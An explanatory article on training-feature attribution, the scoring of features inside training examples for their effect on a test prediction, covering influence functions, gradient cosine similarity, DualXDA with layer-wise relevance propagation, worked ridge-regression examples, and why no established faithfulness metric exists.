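# Why there is no established metric for explanations that link features of training examples to test predictions

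## What is an explanation that links training features to a test prediction?

A machine learning model, such as a program that sorts photographs by what they show, is trained on labeled examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until the outputs fit the labels. The trained model can then make a prediction for a new input, called the test input. People can't interpret the parameters directly, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that trace a prediction back to things a person can inspect. Many of these are attribution methods, which score each candidate cause of the prediction by how much it mattered.

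Suppose a classifier labels a new photograph "zebra". *Feature attribution* scores the parts of that photograph, here its pixels, by how much each contributed to the label. Researchers usually draw the scores over the photograph as a heatmap, which in this case might highlight the stripes. *Training data attribution* instead gives each photograph in the training set a single number, its influence score, for how much it affected the new photograph's label. The score is positive if the training photograph supported the label and negative if it worked against it.

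Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use the zebra to show what each approach leaves out. The heatmap on the stripes does not show where the model learned stripes, which could be from other zebras or from some unrelated pattern in the training set. The influence score identifies a training photograph but does not show what in it mattered, which could equally be the stripes or the dry grass behind the animal.

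*Training-feature attribution* scores the features inside a training example by how much each contributed to that example's effect on a particular test prediction. The name comes from *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which deals with text. The paper's hypothetical example is a model that flags toxic tweets and has wrongly learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity. The model flags the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick", and training data attribution returns the training tweet "shut up!" as influential. A reader who sees the whole training tweet will probably blame the rude words, but highlighting the "!" shows that the exclamation mark is the real problem.

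*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) represents a feature attribution as one score per input feature and a data attribution as one score per training point, both for the same model output. Training-feature attribution needs two indices, one for the training point and one for the feature within it. For a single prediction, 1,000 training images of 224 by 224 pixels therefore give 1,000 data attribution scores but about 50 million training-feature scores.

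The extra detail matters most when the cause of an error is absent from the test input. Bacha and George trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images that contained sheep. The model relied on the square and often labeled sheep without one as cows. An ordinary heatmap of one such test image highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square. The heatmap of the most influential training image highlighted the square.

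Some recent work comes close to this definition without meeting it. In *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately score the parts of a training example, such as a satellite image and a table of traffic figures. But their score is the change in the model's average loss (its error) on test data, so it doesn't explain any single prediction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that whole-example scores offer little insight into which semantic features drive a behavior. They replace the test example with a direction inside the model that represents a concept such as "evil", but they still score training examples whole.

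### Three forms of output

The simplest output is a heatmap on the training example. Unlike an ordinary heatmap on the same picture, it also depends on the test input. In an example from Bacha and George, a training photograph contains a person and a dog. The heatmap highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when it shows a dog. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a version for language models. It scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in a training text by how much the token's log-likelihood differs between two updated copies of the model. In one factual example, the highlighted phrase is "centered on the city of Rome".

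A second form puts a heatmap on each of the two inputs. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) shows a handwritten 9 that a model misread as a 3, next to the five training images most relevant to the mistake. Each training image has its own heatmap and is paired with a separate heatmap on the 9. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the model matched the three horizontal strokes of the training 3s to parts of the slanted 9. But two separate heatmaps don't quite show which stroke matches which part, so the viewer has to match them by eye.

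A feature-pair attribution records how the features of two inputs are matched. It is a table with a row for each feature of one input and a column for each feature of the other, and each cell holds the score of that pair. For example, if inputs *a* and *b* have two features each, all equal to 1, then a model that computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and a model that computes a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ both return 2. Every feature takes part in half of the total in both models, so they produce identical pairs of heatmaps, but the first model's scores lie on the diagonal of its table and the second model's lie off it.

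Most work on such tables concerns models that score how similar two inputs are, and does not involve training data. These models multiply the features of one input by those of the other, so the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that scores for single features are not enough. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) analyzes one basic method and finds that it counts a pair of features as relevant when both are present in the data and the model responds to them jointly. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) builds token-by-token tables for models that pass two texts through the same network and compare the results. The cells of a table add up to the similarity score, with an error of about a thousandth for one pair of sentences with a score of 0.82.

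The same idea can link training data to an output. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores how much a patch in a training image influences a local region of an image generated by a diffusion model.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

Bacha and George include one case in which anyone can compute the scores exactly. It uses ridge regression to fit a linear rule, prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on the training data plus a penalty on large weights, ½ Σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)² + ½λ(w₁² + w₂²), where y is the label and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

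The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but only one training point, (0, 2) with label 2, lies off the first axis. Let the others be (1, 0) with label 1 and (2, 0) with label 2, and let λ be 1. Only the point at (0, 2) contains information about w₂, so w₂ is the value that minimizes ½(2w₂ − 2)² + ½w₂². Setting the derivative, 5w₂ − 4, to zero gives w₂ = 4/5. The same steps give w₁ = 5/6.

For the test point (0, 3), the model predicts 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. The true answer is 3, but the penalty makes the prediction too low. Feature attribution on the test point is trivial, since the second feature gets all 2.4 and the first gets nothing. But it doesn't show where in the training data the model learned to use the second feature.

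For training data attribution, a standard identity rewrites the prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, Σαᵢyᵢ. The weight of training point i is αᵢ = x\*ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ, where x\* is the test point and X is the table of training inputs. The matrix in the brackets is diagonal here, with entries 6 and 5, so the weight is (0 × xᵢ₁)/6 + (3 × xᵢ₂)/5. This is zero for both points on the first axis and 6/5 for the point at (0, 2). That point has label 2, so it contributes 6/5 × 2 = 2.4, which is the whole prediction.

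The last step is already visible in the formula. Each weight is a sum of two terms, one for each feature of the training point, and training-feature attribution keeps them apart:

| Training point | Label | Credit to its first feature | Credit to its second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |

The credit depends on the test point. At (3, 0), the prediction is 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. The first features of (1, 0) and (2, 0) receive 0.5 and 2.0 of the credit, and the point at (0, 2) receives none.

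This example is clear but easy. The point that matters has a zero in its first feature, so a reader could identify the right feature without any method. A deep network has no comparable formula, and even in small models the correct score can be defined in more than one defensible way.

### Faithfulness and its stand-ins

A metric here is a procedure that gives an explanation a numerical score for quality, so that researchers can compare methods without judging by eye. They most want to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what actually drives the quantity it is meant to explain. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case.

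The sheep with red squares show that a faithful heatmap can look wrong. The heatmap highlights a corner of the picture, which will seem odd, perhaps broken, to someone who expects a sheep classifier to use the sheep. An outline of the animal would look much better but would be unfaithful. Unfaithful heatmaps also occur in practice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to the model's parameters or to the training labels. A heatmap that stays much the same when the model changes cannot be evidence about what the model learned.

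Plausibility can also influence the choice of method. Bacha and George tried two ways of finding influential training images. One returned images that resembled the test image, while the other often returned odd-looking outliers. They preferred the first, partly because its choices made sense to a human viewer (it also took less computation). That preference is reasonable for a tool meant for people, but the outliers may have affected the prediction, and a viewer can't tell whether they did from how plausible they look.

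The direct way to check an explanation would be to compare it with the ground truth, a correct explanation known independently of the method under test. For the ridge model, the ground truth is the table above, at least under one definition of credit. Deep networks normally have no known ground truth, which Yolcu and colleagues name as a main reason why evaluation is hard. Researchers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for faithfulness. For instance, they might blank out the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the training image loses its effect on the test prediction.

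Each proxy depends on its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states that two ways of measuring faithfulness can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order. Both works concern explanations in general, including ordinary feature attribution, which researchers have been measuring the longest.

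A metric needs more than a published formula to count as established. Several independent groups should use it, because readers can't compare methods across papers if only its inventors apply it. Someone should also have tested it against known answers. A metric would fail such a test, however widely it was used, if it gave a better score to an explanation crediting (1, 0) in the ridge example than to the table above. Shared software should include the metric, because small differences in implementation, such as the color that replaces a blanked-out pixel, can change the result.

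Researchers have developed metrics for feature attribution over the past decade, and a smaller number for training data attribution. Training-feature attribution combines the two. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025), the final version of the work with the misread 9, evaluates its whole-example scores with extensive quantitative analysis but verifies its feature-level explanations qualitatively. Why have the existing metrics not been extended to these explanations?

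## How are these explanations computed?

Most methods first compute an influence score for one training example and one test input, then apply feature attribution to that score. Bacha and George describe this approach in general terms. Feature attribution usually explains a single number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a zebra. An influence score is also a single number, so researchers can pair any method for scoring training examples with any method for scoring features. This makes new methods easy to invent but hard to evaluate, because a bad heatmap can come from a bad influence score, a bad feature attribution, or both.

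### Differentiating an influence score

Most influence scores use gradients. The loss measures the model's error on one example. Its gradient lists, for each model parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient. We call the gradient on a training example g_train and the gradient on the test example g_test.

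The *influence function* comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how fast the test loss would fall if one training example had slightly more weight in training:

influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example pulls the parameters in a direction given by g_train. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into movement, since parameters move easily where the training loss is flat and hardly at all where it curves steeply. Multiplying by g_test converts the movement into a change in the test loss. A positive score means that the example helps. (Bacha and George put a minus sign in front, so in their version a helpful example has a negative score.)

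The ridge regression from the previous section has weights 5/6 and 4/5, and H is the diagonal matrix with entries 6 and 5. For the training point (0, 2), the model predicts 1.6 instead of 2. The gradient is the error times the input, or −0.4 × (0, 2) = (0, −0.8). For the test point (0, 3), the model predicts 2.4 instead of 3, and the gradient is −0.6 × (0, 3) = (0, −1.8). The influence of the training point on the test point is (−1.8 × −0.8)/5 = 0.288.

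That figure describes the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight, and it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the example. Without (0, 2), the training data contain no information about the second feature, so w₂ drops to zero. The test loss, which is half the squared error, then rises from 0.18 to 4.5. This increase of 4.32 is fifteen times what the influence function predicts.

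In a deep network, the main obstacle is the Hessian, H. ResNet-18, the small image classifier that Bacha and George use, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. H can also have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions. Koh and Liang dealt with these by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. Researchers approximate the product with H⁻¹, but even that can be slow. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) estimate that one approximation, LiSSA, would take roughly a year to compute the influence of every training image on itself in a dataset of animal photographs.

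The influence of a training image depends on its pixels, so the influence has a derivative with respect to each pixel. Koh and Liang computed these derivatives in 2017 but used them for data poisoning, which means altering training data to corrupt the model's predictions. According to Bacha and George, Koh and Liang did not recognize that the derivatives could serve as an explanation.

For text classifiers, Pezeshkpour and colleagues differentiate the influence score with respect to the training text. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so they take derivatives with respect to the numbers that BERT, the language model they used, assigns to each token. The method then reduces each token's derivatives to one score.

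Full influence functions required too much computation for the researchers, so they used two scores that require less. One is relative influence, a normalized influence function, which they computed from BERT's last layer only. The other is the Euclidean similarity between the model's internal representations of the training and test texts. To attribute either score to individual tokens, they used plain gradients or *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline to the actual input.

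What the heatmap can mean depends on the choice of score. Euclidean similarity doesn't use labels. If someone changes the label of the training tweet "shut up!" from toxic to harmless without changing the model, the similarity score and its heatmap stay the same, although the tweet is now evidence for the opposite label. Yolcu and colleagues note this as a limitation of similarity scores in general, since the scores do not depend on the class that the model predicted.

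One of the three ways Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the results is with heatmaps on the training texts that have the highest and lowest influence. Heatmaps are useful for patterns that don't depend on a single token. For example, a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another may rely on how many words the two sentences share. A list of words would not reveal this, but a reader might notice it in highlighted pairs of sentences.

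To detect artifacts that consist of single tokens, the method aggregates explanations across training texts. For one test text, it takes the top and bottom 10% of training texts by influence, extracts the highest-scoring token from each, and sorts these tokens by frequency. If a toxicity classifier relies on exclamation marks, "!" should rank near the top. The output is a short list of tokens that doesn't show which training text each one came from.

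Their third option, the *discriminator*, is a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained to distinguish the most influential training texts from the least influential by their words. It doesn't use feature attribution. A large weight means that a word tends to appear in influential texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count this as a variant of training-feature attribution, but it only finds correlations across texts. If "!" usually appears next to "lol", "lol" can get a large weight even if it has no effect on any text's influence.

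### Gradient cosine similarity

Of Bacha and George's two methods, influence functions produced the odd-looking outliers that put them off that method. A training example with a large loss tends to have a long gradient, which can give it a high score for many unrelated test images. *Gradient cosine similarity* removes the effect of the gradient's length.

The derivation starts from a single additional training step. Suppose the step changes the parameters just enough to lower the loss on the training example by a small amount ε. The shortest step that does this is −ε g_train/‖g_train‖², where ‖g_train‖ is the length of the gradient. To a first approximation, it changes the test loss by

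−ε (g_testᵀ g_train)/‖g_train‖²

The test loss therefore falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives a symmetric score between −1 and 1, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

S = (g_testᵀ g_train)/(‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖)

Gradient cosine similarity takes much less compute because its formula has no Hessian. It describes what one more training step would do to the finished model, whereas the influence function describes how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on slightly different data.

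Bacha and George chose this score partly because it did best in an earlier comparison by Hanawa and colleagues, which tested three minimal requirements for explanations based on similar examples. Those requirements concern only the choice of whole training examples, so meeting them is not evidence that the score's derivatives pick out the right pixels.

The heatmap is the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image, with the parameters and the test image fixed. Raw gradients of this kind tend to look speckled, so Bacha and George apply *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

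heatmap = (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓS(x_train + noiseₖ, test example)

For their main examples, they fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and averaged over 50 noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the pixel range. They describe the smoothing as a way to reduce noise and make the heatmaps more visually appealing. Visual appeal has nothing to do with faithfulness, and without a metric it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is cosmetic.

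The same calculation works for training images that hurt a prediction, which rank lowest. In one case, the classifier mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the heatmap highlighted the dog.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a change in each feature, not how much each feature contributed. The ridge example shows that the two can differ greatly. In the previous section, splitting the prediction for (0, 3) into parts credited all 2.4 to the second feature of the training point (0, 2) and none to the first.

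Now differentiate the influence of 0.288 instead. With the weights and H fixed, the influence of a training point (x₁, x₂) with label 2 is

−0.36 (5/6 x₁ + 4/5 x₂ − 2) x₂

At (0, 2), the derivative is −0.6 for the first feature and −0.432 for the second. The first feature therefore gets the larger score (ignoring the sign), even though it is zero at this point and did not contribute to the prediction.

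The arithmetic is right, and the result makes sense as a measure of sensitivity. If the first feature rose a little and the label stayed at 2, the model's error on the point would shrink, so the point would have less influence on the weights.

Gradient cosine similarity instead gives both features a score of zero. The gradients (0, −0.8) and (0, −1.8) point in the same direction, so S is at its maximum of 1, where small changes have no first-order effect. SmoothGrad partly fixes this by averaging over noisy copies. With enough copies, the second feature's score becomes slightly positive, while the first feature's score stays at zero. Gradients in a deep network almost never align perfectly, so the exact zeros are a peculiarity of the small model.

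| Method | Score of the first feature of (0, 2) | Score of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the prediction | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient of the influence function | −0.6 | −0.432 |
| Gradient of the gradient cosine similarity, without smoothing | 0 | 0 |

A common variant in feature attribution multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. This would change the first feature's score from −0.6 to 0, because that feature's value is zero. The method doesn't require this multiplication, so anyone grading the rows of this table first has to decide what the scores are supposed to mean.

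### Splitting the prediction into parts

The ridge model needed no derivatives because its prediction is a sum over training points. A deep network's prediction is not such a sum, but Yolcu and colleagues make it one by replacing the last layer. Their method, DualXDA, developed out of DualView, which was used to explain the misread 9.

The first step is to split the network into two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is every layer before the last, turns an input into a list of numbers called the hidden features f. The last layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features.

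Next, they replace the last layer with a *support vector machine*, or SVM. This is also a linear classifier, with one list of weights w_c for each class c, but it learns in a different way. It tries to give each training example a score for its own class that is at least 1 higher than its score for any other class. If ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short, the SVM minimizes

½‖W‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

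where W contains the weights of all classes and the constant C sets the price of falling short.

A standard result about SVMs is that the best weights are themselves weighted sums of the training examples' hidden features:

w_c = Σᵢ λᵢ_c fᵢ

The coefficient λᵢ_c is positive or zero if example i belongs to class c, and negative or zero otherwise. Each example's coefficients sum to zero across the classes, so its positive weight for its own class is balanced by negative weights for others. Examples that exceed the required margin have coefficients of zero and do not affect the prediction. The remaining examples are the *support vectors*.

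The score of a test input for class c is then a sum with one term per training example:

w_cᵀ f_test = Σᵢ λᵢ_c fᵢᵀ f_test

Each term is the influence score of one training example. It combines a coefficient that is the same for every test input with an inner product that measures how well the hidden features of the training example match those of the test input.

If the only training data are a cat photograph with hidden features (1, 0) and a dog photograph with hidden features (0, 1), and C isn't very small, the SVM gives the class "cat" the weights (½, −½). The coefficients are therefore ½ for the cat photograph and −½ for the dog photograph. A test photograph with hidden features (3, 1) gets a cat score of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The cat photograph contributes 1.5 to this score and the dog photograph contributes −0.5.

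Once the SVM is trained, each influence score takes only one inner product to compute. Yolcu and colleagues report that their method produces explanations up to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions. The user has to choose C. A high value concentrates the credit on a few training examples, while a low value spreads it over many. They found that the best value depends on the dataset and the metric.

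The SVM also connects this family of methods to the previous one. Yolcu and colleagues prove that, unless a training example lies exactly on the margin, its term in the sum equals its influence function in the SVM, which is the rate at which the class score would fall as the example's weight in training is reduced.

The proof treats the feature extractor as fixed, but the same training examples also shaped it, and the influence score leaves that out. The network might have learned to detect whiskers from a cat photograph that still receives a score of zero because the SVM classifies it correctly by a wide margin. The explanation is also about the SVM, which only approximates the original last layer. In the paper's tests, the SVM was about as accurate as the original network over a wide range of values of C, but very strong regularization made it substantially less accurate on two of the three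 datasets.

### Carrying each part back to the pixels

An inner product is a sum over hidden features, so each training example's score splits into terms λᵢ_c × fᵢₖ × f_testₖ, one for each hidden feature k. The ridge model's features were the inputs themselves, so the calculation could stop there. In a deep network, the hidden features are hard for a person to interpret, so DualXDA has to translate them into pixels.

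It uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, an established method of feature attribution. LRP starts with an amount of relevance at the end of the network and passes it backward one layer at a time. In the basic version, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs of unit k, aⱼ is the activation of input j, and wⱼₖ is the weight connecting input j to unit k. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

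DualXDA makes two of these backward passes, one through the test image and one through the training image. Each pass starts from the whole influence score, so each heatmap accounts for all of it. Adding the test heatmaps for all training examples gives approximately the ordinary LRP heatmap of the test image, so each test heatmap shows roughly what one training example contributes to the ordinary one.

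Each pass merges the contributions of all hidden features, so the viewer has to match the two heatmaps by eye. BiLRP, a related method for models that compare two inputs, instead attributes the output to pairs of features.

Yolcu and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a wolf. In the ordinary heatmap, the ears and fur count in favor of "wolf", but the eyes and snout count against it, which is strange for a wolf. The training images that most strongly support the label show wolves in grass or leaves, and where their faces are clearly visible, the test wolf's snout counts in favor of "wolf". The training images that most strongly oppose the label show foxes, and their heatmaps highlight eyes and snouts. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network associates this kind of face more with foxes than with wolves.

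This is a useful hypothesis, and the ordinary heatmap could not have suggested it. But the evidence for it comes from the heatmaps. One could test it directly by covering the foxes' faces, retraining the network, and checking whether the snout still counts against "wolf".

Another example shows why such heatmaps are hard to judge by eye. The test image is a dalmatian, and the training image that most strongly opposes that label shows a dalmatian next to a collie. Because the training image is labeled "collie", the heatmap marks the dalmatian as evidence against "dalmatian". A viewer who didn't know the label could easily take this for a mistake.

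LRP also has several versions, called rules, and users often apply different rules to different layers. Yolcu and colleagues follow a recommended combination, with one change for VGG-16, the network in the wolf example. They use the *flat rule* in its first ten layers to make the heatmaps more legible. This rule divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs regardless of their weights or activations, so what the network learned has no effect on how relevance spreads within those layers.

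### Scoring tokens, patches and concepts

Language models allow a more direct calculation. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so the gradient for a training text is a sum with one term per token, g_train = Σₜ gₜ. Substituting this into the influence function gives

influence = Σₜ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Each term is a score for one token, and the scores add up to the influence of the whole text. Bacha and George cite as a forerunner of their method 2023 work by Grosse and colleagues that applied token-wise influence functions to large language models.

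These token scores require no derivative with respect to the text, but they are easy to misread. Later positions in a text use what the model computed at earlier ones, so a token's score can partly reflect its role in predicting the words that follow. The score also doesn't estimate the effect of deleting the token, because a deletion would change the scores of all the later tokens too.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* computes token scores by comparing two updated copies of the model, which avoids the Hessian. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* uses image patches instead of tokens.

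The units can also be concepts that the network has learned. Yolcu and colleagues describe an extension of DualXDA that represents a concept as a direction v of length 1 in the space of hidden features. The part of a training example's score that runs through the concept is

λᵢ_c (fᵢᵀv)(f_testᵀv)

The first bracket measures how strongly the concept is present in the training example, and the second does the same for the test input. If the concepts are at right angles and together span the whole space, their parts add up exactly to the influence score. LRP can then trace each part back to both images, producing a pair of heatmaps for each concept.

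The simplest choice is to treat each neuron in the last hidden layer as a concept. One example applies this to a photograph of a turtle and its most influential training image. What each neuron represents is inferred from the nine training images that activate it most. Of the three most relevant neurons, one responds mainly to turtles, one to dome shapes such as shells, helmets and lamps, and one to scaly or dimpled surfaces, including golf balls and artichokes.

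These labels make the explanation much easier to understand than a map of pixels. They also add another possible source of error, since a person chose each label after looking at nine pictures. The paper notes that single neurons often encode several concepts at once, or only part of one.

### How each group evaluated its method

Yolcu and colleagues compared nine methods for scoring whole training examples, using seven metrics, three datasets and a shared software toolkit. They did no comparable evaluation of the heatmaps. In their one controlled experiment on the heatmaps, they removed parts of the test image, a handwritten 2, so they did not check whether altering the highlighted parts of a training image would change that image's influence on the prediction.

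Bacha and George masked pixels in training images and then trained the model for one more step. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead looked for artifacts they already knew the model used. No two groups ran the same test, so we cannot tell from their results which method is better.

| Method | Form of output | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, pixel derivatives of influence | One derivative per training pixel | None as an explanation; used for data poisoning |
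| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, heatmaps | Token scores on influential training texts | Search for a known pattern of shared words; small user study of the general approach |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, aggregated tokens | List of frequent high-scoring tokens | Search for movie ratings that the model was known to use |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, discriminator | One weight per word in the vocabulary | Same search for movie ratings |
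| Bacha and George | Heatmap on a training image | Masking of training pixels followed by one training step; planted red square; inspection |
| Yolcu and colleagues, DualXDA | Pair of heatmaps for each training and test image | Inspection; removal of parts of one test digit |
| Yolcu and colleagues, concept extension | Score and pair of heatmaps for each concept | Inspection of one example |

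## What would a correct explanation say?

A faithfulness metric needs a target, the quantity that the explanation should match. A weather forecast has an undisputed target, tomorrow's weather, but training-feature attribution has several reasonable ones. The same feature can deserve a large positive score under one target and a negative score under another.

The ridge model is small enough to show this exactly. Its prediction for the test point (0, 3) is 2.4, and everything it learned about the second feature comes from the training point (0, 2), which has label 2. How much credit should the second feature of that training point get? Call this feature c. Its actual value is 2, and the calculations below vary it.

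### Three targets for one feature

A *share* is one term in a sum that adds up to the prediction. In the earlier table of credits, c's share is the whole 2.4. The DualXDA scores of Yolcu and colleagues are also shares. A share describes how a finished calculation breaks down, and it need not match what would happen with different training data.

*Score sensitivity* is the derivative of the influence score with respect to the feature, while the trained model stays fixed. The previous section calculated it for the influence on the test loss. A comparison with the share requires the influence on the prediction itself. The training point's gradient for w₂ is (0.8c − 2)c, the curvature in that direction is 5, and the test value of 3 converts a change in w₂ into a change in the prediction:

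influence on the prediction = −3(0.8c − 2)c/5

At c = 2, this equals 0.48. Its derivative is −3(1.6c − 2)/5, which equals −0.72. (Multiplying both numbers by the test error of 0.6 gives the earlier figures of 0.288 and −0.432.)

The *retraining effect* is the change in the prediction when someone edits the feature and trains the model again. If the label stays at 2, the new weight minimizes ½(cw₂ − 2)² + ½w₂². Setting the derivative, c(cw₂ − 2) + w₂, to zero gives w₂ = 2c/(c² + 1). The prediction for the test point is three times that:

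prediction = 6c/(c² + 1)

At c = 2, this is the original 12/5 = 2.4. At c = 0, it is zero, so deleting the feature lowers the prediction by 2.4, which equals the share.

Researchers often remove a feature by replacing it with its average instead of zero. Suppose the training set contains seven more points on the first axis, for a total of ten. The added points have no effect on w₂, and the average of the second feature is now 2/10 = 0.2. With c = 0.2, the prediction is 1.2/1.04, or about 1.15, a drop of about 1.25.

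For a very small edit, the retraining effect is the formula's slope, 6(1 − c²)/(c² + 1)², which is −18/25 = −0.72 at c = 2.

| Target | Result for the feature c |
|---|---|
| Share of the prediction | +2.4 |
| Score sensitivity, using the influence function | −0.72 per unit |
| Retraining effect of setting c to 0 | Prediction falls by 2.4 |
| Retraining effect of setting c to 0.2 | Prediction falls by about 1.25 |
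| Retraining effect of a tiny increase in c | Prediction falls by 0.72 per unit |

The slope is negative even though the share is +2.4, because the model has to turn c into the label 2, and a larger c needs a smaller weight to do that. As c grows from zero, the prediction rises to a peak of 3 at c = 1 and then declines. The actual value of c is 2, which is past the peak. The prediction therefore depends entirely on the feature, but increasing the feature slightly would lower the prediction. A metric built on one of these facts about the curve will penalize an explanation that correctly reports the other.

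### Faithful to the score or faithful to training

Score sensitivity and the slope of the retraining effect are both −0.72 because of a general result that Koh and Liang (2017) derived in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If training finds the unique minimum of the loss, the derivative of the influence score with respect to a training input equals the rate at which retraining would change the output. They also remarked that this derivative can help identify the features of a training example most responsible for a test prediction, so Bacha and George are not quite right that Koh and Liang missed its use as an explanation.

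The match holds only for tiny edits. Extending the slope of −0.72 from c = 2 down to c = 0 implies that the prediction will rise by 1.44, but it falls by 2.4. Koh and Liang also give a version for edits of any size, which recomputes the influence score for the edited example. In the ridge model, the score drops from 0.48 to 0, so this version gets the direction right but underestimates the fall by a factor of five. The error is this large because one point carries all the information about w₂. In a large dataset, a single example usually matters much less.

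An explanation can thus be faithful to an influence score without being faithful to training. For instance, the heatmap from gradient cosine similarity gave c a value of zero. That is correct for the cosine but not for the retrained prediction, which falls as c rises. To be faithful to training, the heatmap must describe the influence score correctly, and the influence score must describe training correctly.

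Deep networks often fail the second condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence functions and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while influence functions describe a small move away from the trained ones.
- The multiple of the identity matrix that researchers add to the Hessian keeps the parameters close to where they were.
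- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- Software only approximates the product with H⁻¹.

In tests on tasks that included image classification and language modeling, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues argue that the large parts come from asking a different question, not from error. Influence functions closely approximate what they call the *proximal Bregman response function*, which is the effect of removing an example while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues use the same target for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

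Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. If training stopped early and is then continued without one example, the model changes partly because it has trained for longer. Bae and colleagues consider that part of the change a nuisance and suggest that influence functions may be more useful than retraining in this respect.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that an example's influence fades as training goes on, even if training involves no randomness. This limits how well influence functions can predict the results of training. The researchers could still correct a model's mistakes by taking a few more training steps on the influential examples. An influence score can therefore be a good guide to the next few training steps even if it predicts the results of retraining poorly, so a metric has to specify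 which of these it tests.

### What counts as editing a feature?

Choosing the retraining effect as the target leaves several decisions open. The first is whether the label should change when an input is edited. Koh and Liang keep it fixed. In Bacha and George's version of the ridge example, the label equals the feature, so a point at (0, c) has label c. If the label changes with the feature during the edit, then w₂ = c²/(c² + 1) and the prediction is 3c²/(c² + 1). At c = 2, the slope, 6c/(c² + 1)², is 12/25 = +0.48, compared with −0.72 when the label is fixed.

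Neither rule suits every edit. A slightly darker photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label should stay. But if the edit erases the cat from a lawn and keeps the label, retraining also teaches the model to label empty lawns as cats. The measured effect then combines the effect of removing the cat with that of adding a mislabeled example. In *2D-Shapley*, Liu, Just and colleagues (2023) value each cell in a table of training data. They avoid the problem by assuming that someone else supplies the labels, and they leave valuing features and labels jointly to future work.

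The replacement value matters just as much. The average of 0.2 came from a training set of ten points. In the original set of three, the average is 2/3, and removing the feature raises the prediction after retraining by 0.37, to 36/13 (about 2.77). The seven extra points reverse the sign of the effect even though they carry no information about the second feature. Liu and colleagues replace a removed cell with the average of the other cells in its column. That average is zero here, so their rule gives the full drop of 2.4.

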